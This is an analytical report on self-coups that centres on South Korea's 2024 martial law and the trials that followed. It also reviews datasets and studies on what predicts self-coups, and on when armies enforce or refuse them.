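On 21 September 2026 the Seoul Central District Court convicted five senior commanders. *'계엄軍 지휘부' 모두 실형* (Choi Ki-chul, 2026) summarises the findings against each. Yeo In-hyung, head of the Defence Counterintelligence Command, had discussed the plan with Yoon and Kim several times. His notes covered the arrest of 14 prominent people, detention sites and the seizure of the election commission's servers. The judges found that events largely followed these notes and sentenced him to 18 years. Moon Sang-ho of the Defence Intelligence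 Command received 12 years for planning to seize election officials and servers, although his command has no power to investigate anyone in peacetime.

Lee Jin-woo, the capital defence commander, passed on his orders but had told his troops to go unarmed. The day before the declaration, he wrote a memo on using a counter-terrorism unit to seal off the Assembly. On the night of the declaration, Yoon told him to have soldiers enter the chamber and carry the members out one by one, and Lee ordered a subordinate to do so. He was sentenced to 15 years in prison.

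As far as the evidence could establish, General Park learned of his role only that evening. He issued the decree and asked the police chief to close the Assembly, but he forbade the special forces to use tasers or blank ammunition. For lack of proof, the judges acquitted him of ordering the troops to the Assembly, but they sentenced him to ten years in prison on the remaining charges.

The evidence on Kwak Jong-keun, the special warfare commander, is harder to interpret. The Constitutional Court found that Yoon told him the legislators seemed to lack a quorum and that he should "break down the door and drag them out". Three days after the declaration, Kwak said in a broadcast interview that he had considered the order plainly unlawful and had not passed it on, but one of his brigade commanders, Lee Sang-hyun, later testified that he had. Judges have found Kwak's account of what Yoon said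 more convincing than his claim that he held back. The district court found that Kwak played the most active part in trying to stop the vote, but gave him the shortest sentence, nine years, because he had cooperated from the start and testified consistently.

### Where the orders stopped

At least two officers who could have carried out the order to remove legislators did not pass it on. Lieutenant Colonel Kim Hyung-ki, who led a special forces battalion at the Assembly, testified that Lee Sang-hyun gave him the order and that he did not relay it to his men. He told the judges they could punish him for insubordination, because his men had done nothing.

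Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defence Command told the Constitutional Court that Lee Jin-woo had ordered him to go into the Assembly building and pull legislators out. Cho suggested that Lee talk to the special forces commander instead. He also told reinforcements on their way to the Assembly not to cross the Seogang Bridge over the Han River, so they never arrived.

Another colonel had slowed the operation before any soldier arrived. The special forces needed clearance to fly through restricted airspace over Seoul, and Kim Moon-sang, who ran operations at the Capital Defence Command, testified that he withheld it because nobody would tell him the purpose of the flight. This delayed the helicopters by about forty minutes. Only about 60 legislators had reached the building by midnight, so soldiers arriving forty minutes earlier would have found far fewer.

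Yeo's own command was also slow to carry out his orders. He wanted the election commission's servers removed or copied. Jeong Seong-woo, a senior officer under him, testified that the command's lawyers objected and that he himself told the teams to wait at a distance. The Australian Institute of International Affairs reports that military legal officers repeatedly judged the martial law illegal and that some units delayed as a result. Hong Jang-won, the deputy intelligence chief whom Yeo had asked to help locate the 14 people, testified that he stopped writing down the names partway through.

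The police obeyed more fully than the army. Yoon telephoned their chief, Cho Ji-ho, six times. The police let legislators with identification through the gates for about half an hour, but shut everyone out once they had seen the decree. Newsday (2025) reported that the Constitutional Court removed Cho from office in December 2025, finding that he had "actively disrupted" the legislature's work. The police may have found it easier to obey because they only had to keep the gates closed, while the soldiers had to seize elected members in front of cameras.

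Judges have disagreed about who deserves credit for the lack of violence. When the Seoul Central District Court sentenced Yoon in February 2026, it spared him the death penalty partly because it found that he and his associates had tried to limit the use of force. The judges who convicted the five commanders in September attributed the lack of direct force largely to passive field officers and soldiers and to the citizens who resisted, although they credited Lee with sending his men unarmed and Park with banning tasers. The September account fits the evidence better, because a president trying hard to avoid force would not have ordered soldiers to break down a door.

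### Why it failed

The immediate cause was that legislators got into the building. They came at once, and many entered during the half-hour gap in the police blockade. Of those who arrived later, some climbed the walls and others never got in. In all, 190 voted, 39 more than they needed.

The crowd outside the Assembly gave legislators time to vote. Lee Jae-myung, the leader of the opposition Democratic Party, had used a live stream to ask citizens to come because soldiers might arrest Assembly members. Hundreds came, helped legislators get in and stood in front of military vehicles. According to the Australian Institute's article, the arrests might have come before the vote without them. That is plausible, but the crowd was unarmed and could only stop soldiers who were unwilling to hurt it. The soldiers' reluctance and the crowd's courage depended on each other. The Constitutional Court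 credited both, and the public evidence does not show which mattered more.

Some of the reluctance may go back to May 1980, when the military junta sent troops to crush pro-democracy protests in the city of Gwangju and killed around 200 civilians. Kang Won-taek, a political scientist at Seoul National University, told Kuhn that the soldiers felt extremely ashamed after Gwangju, which Kuhn presents as one reason the military balked in 2024. Many South Koreans share this view. But Yeo, Lee and Kwak, who were children in 1980, grew up with the same history as the colonels and still joined in. Memory of Gwangju may explain why the army as a whole disliked the task, but not why some officers carried on and others stalled.

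Secrecy explains more of that difference. Yoon and Kim told a few generals about the plan but kept it from most of the people who would have to carry it out. Yeo had months to get used to the idea, while a battalion commander had minutes and no explanation to give his men. The airspace officer delayed the helicopters by asking an ordinary question that the plotters did not want to answer. Secrecy did reduce the risk of a leak like the one in Tunisia. But Saied's soldiers only had to guard a gate, whereas Yoon's plan required units that had not rehearsed together to enter a crowded building and remove particular people within about an hour.

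Yoon also kept his plan from his own party. Chin and Wright, writing in Asia Times, call it very unusual for a leader to attempt a self-coup without party leaders' prior support. They report that 18 of the party's 108 legislators were among the 190 who voted to lift martial law. The motion would have passed without them, since it needed 151 votes and the other legislators cast 172. Their votes probably mattered more because they showed officers that Yoon was isolated. Defections were essential only on 14 December, when the Assembly impeached Yoon with 204 votes, four more than required. At least 12 of those votes must have come from his own party.

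### Delay as a way to refuse

An officer who slows an order down takes less risk than one who refuses it. Unlike an officer thinking of defying Fujimori, Kim Moon-sang needed no allies. He only asked why a helicopter was flying, a question he could have defended to whichever side won. Cho Sung-hyun similarly answered his general by raising a practical difficulty, which a superior can argue with but can hardly call mutiny.

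These small acts also added up without any coordination among the officers, none of whom could have stopped the operation alone. The troops had to act before 151 legislators voted to lift martial law. Forty minutes lost in the air and an order that a battalion commander did not pass on were together enough to make them miss that deadline. The outcome in Brazil depended largely on one general, whereas Yoon could have replaced any one of these officers and still met resistance from the rest.

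Partial compliance is a limited safeguard. It worked in Seoul because it gave the Assembly time to vote to end martial law. A similar delay in Tunis would have achieved little, since parliament had no such vote under way. It is also hard to tell reluctance from confusion. Some soldiers may have stood still because they objected and others because nobody had given them clear orders, and officers who later faced investigation had an incentive to describe confusion as principle.

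The soldiers also did much of what Yoon wanted. They flew to the Assembly, broke its windows and went inside. A few dozen men willing to hurt people could probably have emptied the chamber before one o'clock, so the outcome depended on the soldiers' hesitation, which Yoon had not expected. A later section covers whether armed AI systems would hesitate too. Croissant told Kuhn that South Korea's democracy is strong in reacting to a crisis but "very weak in preventing crisis". The army's conduct supports his view, since no level of command stopped the troops from setting out.

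### Yoon's removal and the trials

The Assembly's first attempt to impeach Yoon failed because his party boycotted the vote. The second succeeded on 14 December 2024 and suspended him from office. On 4 April 2025 all eight sitting justices of the Constitutional Court voted to remove him. He had argued that the declaration was only a warning to the public about the opposition's conduct. Eungi Hong explains in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading* that the court replied that the law does not recognise martial law declared as a warning. The justices accepted that the opposition had failed to compromise, but held that Yoon should have used the remedies the constitution gave him. Lee Jae-myung won the election that followed in June.

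On 19 February 2026 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Seizing Parliament Is Equivalent to Treason*, the court's central legal point was that even a president can commit that crime if he aims to disrupt the constitutional order. Han Su-hyeon (2026) reports in *'내란 우두머리' 1심 무기징역 윤석열* that the same court sentenced Kim Yong-hyun to 30 years and the police chief to 12.

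Yoon has appealed. In a 79-minute closing statement, he argued that blocking the Assembly for part of one day could not have disabled it, and that soldiers and police had used no violence. The first argument is weak, since the blockade was short only because it failed. The second has some merit, and the trial court counted it in his favour when it chose life imprisonment over death. Prosecutors have again asked for the death penalty, and *Two years after martial law* (Hwang, 2026) reports that the appeal court will rule on 26 January 2027.

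Other cases are further along. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence against Yoon for denying cabinet members their right to deliberate, falsifying the martial law proclamation, and using presidential guards to resist arrest (Kim Tong-hyung, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, 2026). On 4 December 2026 the Seoul High Court reduced his sentence in another case from 30 years to 23, for sending drones into North Korea to provoke a response that would justify martial law. In the same case it sentenced Kim Yong-hyun to 23 years and Yeo to ten (The Korea Times, *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges*, 2026). If that finding stands, Yoon had tried to create the emergency that the constitution requires for martial law.

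A ruling of 19 November 2026 may matter more for future officers. *그날 이후 '법정의 시간', 어디까지 왔나* (Hong Yeon-woo, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court held for the first time that the martial law amounted to an insurrection. But the court overturned the 15-year sentence of the former prime minister, Han Duck-soo, and sent his case back to the appeal court. It required strict proof that he had intended to subvert the constitution at the time of each act. Hong Yeon-woo expects the main issue in the remaining trials to be whether each defendant knew the purpose of what he was doing. The standard is fair to a soldier who boarded a helicopter without knowing why. But asking what the order was for delayed the helicopters in 2024, and the standard gives a future general some reason not to ask.

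### Changes to the law

South Korea's military penal code already punished disobedience only if the order was legitimate, so the officers who stalled had a legal defence. But the law on military service told soldiers to obey their superiors without stating that exception. Legislators have since proposed amending that law to include an explicit right to refuse unlawful orders. This right would help someone in Kim Hyung-ki's position, who recognised that the order was wrong and expected to be held accountable for disobeying it, but it would be less help to soldiers who had been told only where to go.

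In July 2025, the Assembly amended the Martial Law Act. Soldiers and police may no longer enter the Assembly under martial law without the Speaker's permission, and nobody may obstruct its members on their way in. This makes the decision simpler for a captain at the gate, who only has to check whether the Speaker has given permission. The amendment resembles the interim rule that Tunisia lacked.

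## What predicts self-coups, compared with military coups

All seven presidents discussed so far either faced a hostile legislature or had just lost an election. Many other presidents have been in the same position and stayed within the law, so these cases can't show how much either condition raised the risk of a self-coup. To find out, researchers compile records covering many countries and years, and look for conditions that were more common in the years when a leader or an army seized power. Their results suggest that self-coups and military coups are both more likely in bad economic times, but that they tend to occur in countries with different constitutions and histories.

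### Democracies outgrow coups, but perhaps not takeovers

In *The hunt for stable democracy*, Svolik (2014) counted 90 democratic breakdowns between 1789 and 2008. Military coups caused 55 of them, or 61 percent, and executive takeovers caused 27, or 30 percent. Another six came during civil wars and two during popular uprisings. He defines an executive takeover as an elected leader undermining the basic elements of democracy, most often by abolishing or manipulating elections. His examples are Adolf Hitler in Germany, Vladimir Putin in Russia and Hugo Chávez in Venezuela. He counts incumbent takeovers in the wide sense, including some that took years, so his results apply to self-coups only if sudden and gradual takeovers have similar causes.

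Political scientists call a democracy consolidated once it is unlikely to revert to authoritarian rule, but nobody can observe this directly. *Which Democracies Will Last?* (Svolik 2014) infers it from how long democracies have survived. If democracies consolidate, their risk of breaking down should drop sharply at some age and stay low. Svolik's change-point model estimates whether such a drop occurred and at what age. He distinguished between coups and takeovers by incumbents because a drop in one risk could hide the lack of a drop in the other.

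For coups, Svolik found a large and lasting drop in risk after about two decades, from 1 in 33 a year to 1 in 200, and he compares the danger to a childhood disease. A democracy that faces a 1 in 33 risk every year for twenty years has about a 54 percent chance of avoiding a coup (32/33 multiplied by itself twenty times) and a 46 percent chance of falling to one. At 1 in 200, the chance of falling to a coup over twenty years is only about 10 percent.

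Svolik found no such drop for takeovers, and concluded that an executive with too much power remains a threat however old the democracy is. This is his most important result for self-coups, but it is less certain than his result for coups, because a real decline would be hard to detect with only 27 takeovers in more than two centuries. Some takeovers in young democracies may also be missing from the data because a coup came first. President Mohamed Morsi of Egypt gave himself broad powers by decree within months of taking office in 2012, and the army removed him the next year. Svolik writes that nobody will ever know whether Morsi would have allowed another competitive election. A researcher has to record such a case as a coup, even if a takeover would have followed. Since young democracies have the most coups, their risk of takeover may look lower than it was, which would make any later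 decline harder to see.

Other researchers do find that established democracies are safer. Chin and Wright write in Asia Times that self-coups typically do not happen in countries with a long democratic history, which they think builds civic habits and organisations. In *Regime Transitions Revisited*, Djuve (2021) found that narrowly defined takeovers had happened only in countries scoring below 0.75 on a 0-to-1 index of electoral democracy. This is compatible with Svolik's finding because an old democracy can still be a poor one. Venezuela had held competitive elections for four decades when Chávez took office. A democracy's quality therefore probably protects it against takeovers better than its age does.

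South Korea in 2024 illustrates the difference between the two risks. It had been a democracy for 37 years, well past the age at which Svolik finds that the risk of a military coup falls. Few people expected its generals to seize power, but its president attempted a self-coup. The attempt failed, so it would not count as a breakdown in data like Svolik's, which cover only democracies that ended.

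Svolik also found that poor countries and those with stagnant economies faced a higher risk of both coups and takeovers. Coups were most likely in former military dictatorships, such as Thailand, and were the main cause of democratic breakdown during the Cold War. Takeovers tended to occur in new democracies that had a presidential constitution or were rich in natural resources, as Russia and Venezuela were. One plausible reason is that a president with oil revenue can reward supporters and soldiers without asking the legislature for new taxes.

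A history of military rule does not prevent self-coups, however. Peru, Guatemala, Brazil and South Korea had all been under military rule within living memory when their presidents attempted them.

### What the newer datasets count

Researchers have published several larger datasets since 2014, and their totals differ widely because they count different things.

Baturo and Tolstrup use the broadest definition and record 495 takeover events by 279 leaders in 132 countries between 1918 and 2019. The leaders include dictators who weakened their own parties' control over them. Goldsmith counts only sudden and illegal moves and finds 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022. Chin and Wright restrict their list further, to leaders who had won office democratically, and find 46 attempts since 1945.

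Zhu (2024), in *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, defines the event differently, as extending a leader's time in office beyond the original limit by extra-constitutional means. Zhu found 83 attempts between 1945 and 2023. The definition does not require sudden force, so the list includes Putin's move to the post of prime minister in 2008, while a protégé held the presidency. It also includes President Carlos Menem's amendment of Argentina's constitution in the 1990s so that he could run again, which most people would not call a coup of any kind.

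Zhu's definition also leaves out leaders who seize power without prolonging their stay in office. Zhu does not count Fujimori's closure of Congress in April 1992, and instead dates Fujimori's attempt to the 1993 constitution that let him seek re-election. By the same rule, Yoon's martial law would count only if he had gone on to lengthen his term. Zhu took 279 cases from Baturo and Tolstrup's data and excluded 229 because the leader had not tried to extend his time in office. Zhu's results therefore describe attempts to stay in office longer, which are related to self-coups but distinct from them, and often need compliant judges more than soldiers.

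The 46 attempts in Chin and Wright's data are the closest to the cases in earlier sections. More than half targeted the legislature or the courts, and about 40 percent aimed to undermine an election or keep its winner out of office. Only a quarter involved an emergency declaration like Yoon's or Saied's, and about one leader in five suspended or annulled the constitution. Attacks on opposition parties and interference in elections were much more common than either.

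A third of the 46 attempts took place in the decade before December 2024. Chin and Wright add that self-coups have caused more democratic breakdowns than coups since the early 1990s. Svolik's 61 percent for coups therefore describes two centuries of history better than the present. Chin and Wright suggest that self-coups have increased because democracies have become less willing to punish coup leaders by withholding recognition, aid or trade, and because politics in many countries has come to revolve around individual leaders, although they say the rise needs more research. Part of the rise is probably due to the growth in the number of elected governments after the Cold War, which put more leaders in a position to attempt a self-coup. Counting attempts per elected leader would show how much of the rise this growth explains.

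Goldsmith's main statistical finding is that international economic aid tends to make competitive elections less likely after a self-coup. The pattern differs after ordinary coups. He presents the analysis as an illustration of how his data can be used, so the finding is tentative. It could mean that aid helps a leader survive without elections, or that donors give more to governments they already consider stable.

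### Presidential constitutions

Zhu's third chapter contains one of the few statistical tests of what comes before self-coup attempts. It covers 9,434 country-years (each is one country observed for one year) between 1945 and 2018, of which 78 included an attempt. Zhu used logistic regression, which estimates how much each condition changes the odds of an attempt when the other conditions are held fixed. The figures below come from Zhu's corrected version, which reduces the errors this method tends to make when events are rare.

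Zhu found that the odds of an attempt were 4.87 times as high in presidential democracies as in dictatorships run by a dominant party, and 2.08 times as high in personalist dictatorships, where one leader controls the army, policy and the succession. (Zhu's summary gives "approximately three times" for personalist dictatorships, but the regression table does not support that figure.) For a country that is average in other respects, Zhu estimates the yearly chance of an attempt at about 1 percent under a dominant party, 2 percent under a personalist dictator and 4.7 percent in a presidential democracy.

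The regression compares governments with the same score on Polity, a scale of democracy from −10 to +10, so its 4.7 percent estimate describes a presidential democracy with a mediocre score. A typical one is much safer, because presidential democracies usually score far above one-party dictatorships and each extra point lowers the odds of an attempt by about 9 percent. Presidential democracies had 27 attempts in 1,642 country-years, or 1.6 percent a year, which is about twice the rate under dominant parties and slightly below the rate under personalist dictators.

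The contrast with parliamentary democracies is sharper, as they saw one attempt in 2,368 country-years. Zhu attributes the gap to presidents' greater independence from the legislature and their command of the armed forces. Part of the gap, however, comes from Zhu's definition, because most parliamentary systems have no term limit for a prime minister to break. Svolik also found presidential constitutions more dangerous, and his definition of a takeover does not depend on term limits. Together, the two studies make the association fairly secure.

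It is harder to say whether the constitution itself creates the danger. Presidential government is common in Latin America and Africa, which account for 58 of the 83 attempts in Zhu's data. The regression does not control for region, so some other feature of those regions could explain part of the result. Countries also rarely switch between presidential and parliamentary government, so researchers have few chances to observe the effects of a switch.

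During the Cold War, democracies usually ended in coups, but Zhu found that the odds of a tenure extension were 55 percent lower than they were afterwards. Zhu thinks the superpowers restrained leaders. Another possible explanation, which Zhu offers for Africa, is that many countries adopted multiparty elections and term limits only in the 1990s, which gave leaders limits to evade. This also explains how more leaders could evade limits while more of them left office on time. Zhu found that the time a leader had already spent in power had no clear effect on the odds of an extension.

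### Legislatures that obstruct but cannot punish

Presidential government matters partly because it allows the president's opponents to control the legislature. Helmke's *Institutions on the Edge* explains why this sometimes leads to a crisis, using bargaining theories developed to explain war. Fighting hurts both sides, so a president and a hostile legislature would normally do better to strike a deal. They fight when they cannot reach a deal or cannot trust each other to keep it. A president who gives way today cannot be sure that the same legislature won't remove him next year.

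Helmke argues that concentrating power in the executive makes such crises more likely when opponents control the legislature, and that they can spread to the courts. The more power the office carries, the more the opposition gains by removing the president, and the more the president loses if removed. A powerful president may therefore break the law even though the office's powers should make that less necessary.

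In Helmke's account, the decision depends on whether the president believes a deal is possible and on the risk of punishment, since a court may void the decree and a legislature may impeach. Pion-Berlin and colleagues object that Helmke treats impeachment as final, when a president with the army's support could ignore it. Their objection is sound, but it bears more on whether a self-coup succeeds than on why a president attempts one.

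Serrano and Castillo, who both risked removal, fit Helmke's account closely. Fujimori fits less well, because he had made deals with Congress for a year. He may have wrongly concluded that further deals were impossible, or he may not have wanted any more. Helmke's evidence comes from eighteen Latin American countries between 1985 and 2008, a period with few self-coups. Hostile legislatures are also very common, while self-coup attempts are rare. Even in presidential democracies, there was no attempt in more than 98 of every 100 years in Zhu's data. A hostile legislature is therefore a poor warning sign by itself, though it may well be close to a necessary condition for a president to send troops against it.

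Djuve found that takeovers were most common where courts and legislatures placed moderate constraints on the executive. She measured how far they constrained the executive in practice and compared this with a record of regime changes going back to 1789. She argues that unconstrained leaders have little reason to seize more power, while strongly constrained leaders have a reason but no opportunity. Moderate constraints can frustrate a leader but cannot reliably stop him. The pattern held when she controlled for how democratic the country was.

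Djuve then tested whether the same constraints predicted coups and popular uprisings, and found no significant effect. The estimate for legislative constraints and coups is fairly large but imprecise, so the test could have missed a real effect, and her description of the effects as "vanishingly small" is too strong. A safer conclusion is that middling constraints clearly predict takeovers but may or may not predict coups.

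Her record also defines self-coups broadly, including extensions of presidential term limits, laws that severely restrict the opposition, and elections with substantial fraud where earlier ones had been fair. Few of these require sending soldiers to parliament. The logic still fits Peru in 1992, where Congress could annul a few decrees that mattered to Fujimori and the army but could not defend itself against military force.

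Middling levels of democracy, as distinct from middling constraints, predict both kinds of breakdown. Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018), in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, examined more than 1,900 regimes and found that those mixing democratic and autocratic features were more likely to end in a coup and also more likely to end in a change guided by the incumbent. These were the two most common ways for a regime to end. Measures that protect the president of such a regime from the army may therefore do nothing to stop the president from moving against the legislature.

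### Economic crisis

*Economic crisis and regime transitions from within* (Djuve and Knutsen, 2024) found that economic crises were associated with regime changes that incumbents led or helped to lead, but the link was systematic only for changes that did not liberalise the regime. The study covered more than 2,000 regimes in about 200 countries between 1789 and 2018. It tested two ways a crisis might affect what an incumbent does. A crisis might give a leader the chance to seize powers he already wanted, while voters are desperate and blame the legislature, or it might strengthen the opposition until the leader offers reforms to survive.

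This supports the idea that a crisis is an opportunity for the leader. Djuve's dissertation gives the example of Peru, where Fujimori took office during an economic collapse and closed Congress two years later. Tunisia had a health emergency and a weak economy in July 2021, when Saied froze parliament and crowds celebrated. In *Citizen Action and Elite Responses* (2025), Djuve and Knutsen extend the reasoning to mass opposition movements, which may frighten leaders into democratising or give them an opening to change the regime to suit themselves.

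In Zhu's regression, by contrast, neither average income nor economic growth had a significant effect. The margin of error allows for a crisis to have some effect, but probably not a large one. By a rough calculation from the published estimates, a fall in income to 10 percent below its recent average could do anything from lowering the odds of an attempt by 30 percent to raising them by 18 percent.

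The studies may conflict because they counted different things. Amending a term limit takes patience and a cooperative legislature, and a leader can do it in good times, perhaps more easily than in bad ones, whereas a leader who seizes power suddenly needs an excuse, which a crisis provides. Djuve and Knutsen's category is also an imprecise measure of self-coups, because it includes restructurings that leave a country no more or less democratic. Svolik, who used a third definition, found that stagnation raised the risk of takeovers. The evidence therefore favours a link between economic trouble and self-coups, although nobody seems to have tested it on sudden and illegal seizures alone.

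Average income is a weaker predictor. Djuve, Knutsen and Wig found that regimes break down more often overall in poor countries, but the link was strongest for popular uprisings. Svolik found that poverty raised the risk of takeovers, while Zhu found no link between income and tenure extensions.

### Why the success rates disagree

Chin and Wright report that more than four in five self-coup attempts by elected leaders succeed, compared with half of military coups. Zhu finds that 64 of 83 attempts to extend tenure succeeded, or 77 percent. Pion-Berlin and colleagues recoded the Cline Center's coup data and found 31 self-coups. In their data, only two of seven attempts in presidential democracies succeeded, compared with both attempts in parliamentary democracies and 18 of 21 in dictatorships.

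With only seven cases, reclassifying one changes the success rate substantially. If Pion-Berlin and colleagues had counted El Salvador in 2020 as a success, the rate would have risen from 29 to 43 percent. But chance is not enough to explain the disagreement. If the true rate were 80 percent, seven attempts would produce two or fewer successes only about once in 200 times.

The main reason is probably that the researchers disagree about which successes to include. If more than four-fifths of Chin and Wright's 46 attempts succeeded, at least 37 succeeded and at most nine failed. Pion-Berlin and colleagues list a similar number of failures, five, but only two successes in presidential democracies. Their definition requires the use or threat of coercion against another branch of government, whereas many of Chin and Wright's cases involve harassing opposition parties or interfering in elections.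 A leader can do that quietly and with less help, so it is likely to succeed more often than sending soldiers into a legislature.

Zhu's breakdown by method supports this. Leaders who removed term limits succeeded in all ten attempts, and those who declared themselves leader for life succeeded in all seven. Allowing re-election where the constitution had forbidden it worked 26 of 37 times. In Zhu's table, all three leaders who refused to accept an election result failed, though the text reports one success in four attempts. Most of these methods give judges or legislators something to approve, but a leader who has lost an election must persuade people to ignore votes they have already counted. The groups are small, and leaders powerful enough to rule for life could probably have succeeded by other methods too.

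Researchers also have to decide when a plan becomes an attempt. The Cline Center first recorded Brazil's coup plot of December 2022 as an attempted coup and later reclassified it as a conspiracy. The change is defensible because Bolsonaro never signed the decree, but it removes a failure and so raises any success rate based on attempts. Such decisions are common. In two updates published in 2025 and 2026, the Cline Center added 161 events, 113 of them after reviewing cases that other researchers had included in their datasets or discarded.

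The hardest problem is that leaders choose when to act. Chin and Wright point out that a president presumably tries a self-coup only when the chance of success looks good. A president who sounds out the generals and hears a refusal may give up, so no attempt enters the data. A success rate of 80 percent, even if reliable, would therefore describe leaders who liked their odds and a few desperate ones, like Castillo, rather than the chance an average president would have.

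The same problem can distort the search for predictors. Suppose strong courts deter every president except those who have already won over the judges. The few attempts in countries with strong courts would then mostly succeed, and someone who studied only attempts would conclude that courts do nothing to prevent self-coups. Researchers avoid this mistake by including years without an attempt, as Zhu and Djuve do. But they still cannot tell whether a president who made no attempt had no wish to seize power or wanted to and did not dare.

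Military plotters also choose when to act, and half of them fail, so careful timing alone does not explain why self-coups succeed more often. Zhu mentions that incumbents have access to state resources, influence over judges and security services, and time to win over allies before acting. Plotters in the army usually have to organise in secret, which makes it hard to learn who will join them. Presidents may also be more selective about when to act, because they can test support in a private conversation and drop the idea without anyone recording a failure. Incumbents' advantages therefore probably explain some of the gap between the 80 percent success rate for self-coups and the 50 percent rate for military coups, but nobody knows how much.

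The table below compares the predictors. "Fairly firm" means that more than one study supports the finding, and "tentative" means that the evidence comes from one study or one region. The column on incumbents covers all kinds of takeovers, because few of the studies isolate self-coups.

| Predictor | Military coups | Self-coups and other incumbent takeovers | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | Higher risk | Higher risk in one study, no clear effect in another | Tentative for coups; disputed for takeovers |
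| Stagnation or economic crisis | Higher risk | Higher risk, though not for tenure extensions | Fairly firm, but untested on self-coups alone |
| Mix of democratic and autocratic features | Higher risk | Higher risk | Fairly firm |
| Past military dictatorship | Higher risk | No clear effect known | Tentative |
| Cold War period | More common | Tenure extensions less common | Fairly firm on timing; the reason is disputed |
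| Presidential constitution | Not identified as a predictor | Higher risk | Fairly firm as an association; uncertain as a cause |
| Natural resource wealth | Not identified as a predictor | Higher risk | Tentative |
| Middling constraints from courts and legislature | No significant effect found | Higher risk | Tentative; rests on a broad definition of takeover |
| Hostile legislature | Not tested in these studies | Higher risk of self-coups | Tentative; Latin American evidence |
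| Age of the democracy | Risk falls sharply after about twenty years | No fall found | Tentative for both; weaker for takeovers, with only 27 cases |

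## When armed forces enforce a self-coup and when they refuse

Most of the predictors in the table above concern why presidents attempt self-coups. Few datasets record what the soldiers then did, and Lee complained in 2025 of a "noticeable lack of empirical work" on the military's role as a guardrail in democracies. Researchers have mostly had to compare cases, as Pion-Berlin and colleagues did with the nine attempts below.

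| Attempt | What the president wanted | What the armed forces did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan, 1958 | To avoid losing the coming elections | Supported him | Success: martial law, assembly closed |
| Uruguay, 1973 | To fight Marxist insurgents and stop the legislature's corruption inquiries | Supported him | Success: a council of state replaced Congress |
| Peru, 1992 | To make security policy by decree | Supported him | Success: a compliant Congress replaced the old one |
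| Guatemala, 1993 | To avoid impeachment | Refused | Failure: president resigned |
| Indonesia, 2001 | To avoid impeachment | Refused | Failure: president removed |
| Ecuador, 2005 | To dismiss the Supreme Court | Withdrew support and escorted him out | Failure: president lost office |
| The Gambia, 2016 | To overturn his election defeat | Refused and backed his opponent | Failure: West African states intervened |
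| El Salvador, 2020 | To force a loan through the legislature | Supported him | Failure: president backed down after a court ruling |
| United States, 2021 | To overturn his election defeat | Did not support him | Failure: Congress finished the count |

They conclude that military backing separates the self-coups that succeed from those that fail. Three of the four attempts with the army's support succeeded, and all five without it failed. If support made no difference, the chance of all three successes falling among the supported attempts would be one in 21. But Guatemala's army tolerated Serrano's decree for most of a week, and if that counts as support, the chance rises to about one in eight.

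In two of the successful cases, the military later removed the president. In Pakistan, General Ayub Khan, whom President Iskander Mirza had put in charge of martial law, forced Mirza out within three weeks. Uruguay's generals kept President Juan María Bordaberry as the head of a government they increasingly ran, then removed him in 1976. Both presidents had helped close the legislature, which might otherwise have given them some protection against the army.

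The Gambia is also a doubtful example of an army deciding the outcome. President Yahya Jammeh declared a 90-day state of emergency after losing the election. Pion-Berlin and colleagues write that his army's dissent forced him to leave office, but in a footnote they say that a military operation by neighbouring states forced him out.

### Does military support decide the outcome?

Officers may back a president because they already expect him to win, so their support may partly reflect his strength. One way to check is the timing of their decision. Peru's commanders declared their support for Fujimori within minutes, and Tunisian soldiers were at the gates of parliament within hours, before anyone could be sure how the public or foreign governments would react. Brazil's army commander refused while the decree was still a draft. In these cases the army chose early enough to influence what followed.

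In Guatemala and Ecuador, officers abandoned the president late. Serrano had already lost the support of the Constitutional Court, the US government and much of the business community, and Ecuador's Congress had already voted to remove Gutiérrez, so the officers may simply have been joining the winning side. Timing can't fully settle whether officers were following the likely winner, because Fujimori's commanders in Peru knew how unpopular Congress was and could have guessed in advance that the public would approve.

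Even open military support may not be enough for a self-coup to succeed. Chin and Wright argue in Asia Times that a self-coup requires many people to coordinate, including party allies as well as generals, and that most failures happen when such elites defect. Yoon failed even though his senior commanders supported him. GIGA's researchers write that his attempt failed "only because" opposition parties and civil society resisted quickly and together, and that a less amateurish attempt might have worked. This understates the role of the officers who stalled, but it is right that the generals' consent did not decide the outcome.

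The attempts in El Salvador and South Korea failed despite open military support, but every successful attempt compared here had at least the army's tolerance.

### Obedient armies and armies with a veto

In *Explaining Military Behavior During Self-Coups*, Grewal theorizes that the armies least likely to stage their own coups are the most likely to help a president carry out a self-coup. An apolitical army makes a self-coup easier because it is inclined to obey. Grewal describes a politicized army as an additional veto player, meaning an actor whose consent the president needs.

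In *Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups*, Grewal bases this theory on two of his explanations for Tunisia: a neglected army is easier to win over than one that already has money and power, and officers trained to obey may see refusal as political. He has announced a test of the theory on a new cross-national dataset of military behaviour during self-coups, but the paper's abstract gives no results. Croissant and Kuehn plan to compare military roles across countries with different legacies of civilian control, which should also test the theory. For now it rests on cases, and Tunisia is weak evidence because it helped inspire the theory.

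Several other cases fit this pattern. The armies of Guatemala and Indonesia had long been involved in politics, and both eventually refused a president. Ecuador's army also refused one, five years after some of its officers had helped overthrow another. El Salvador's army, which had largely withdrawn from politics after the 1992 peace accords, entered the legislature when Bukele asked. Brazil fits partly, since two of its commanders refused and the third reportedly agreed.

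However, all three successes in the nine-case table fit the theory badly. The armies of Pakistan, Uruguay and Peru were already political players when their presidents acted, and they helped anyway. A defender of the theory could reply that a veto player may consent in return for something. Peru's officers got a free hand in the war, and the generals in Pakistan and Uruguay eventually gained control of the government. This reply is reasonable, but it weakens the theory, which would then predict how much a president must offer rather than whether the army will help.

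A politicized army can also block a self-coup by staging its own coup. *Coups and Regimes* cites Niger, where President Mamadou Tandja dissolved a court that opposed his attempt at a third term and called a referendum to get his way. The army stopped his self-coup by overthrowing him in 2010, but few people would recommend military coups as a way to protect democracy.

Grewal's argument has more trouble explaining professional armies that refuse. Throughout the second half of 2020, American military leaders signalled that they would not help Trump stay in office, although he had tried to win their loyalty. Pion-Berlin and colleagues note that early in his term he had three current or retired generals in his administration and spoke of "his generals", and that he dismissed or threatened officers who defied him. Peru's army had been out of government for two decades when it refused Castillo,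 though his order was so plainly illegal that the refusal is easy to explain.

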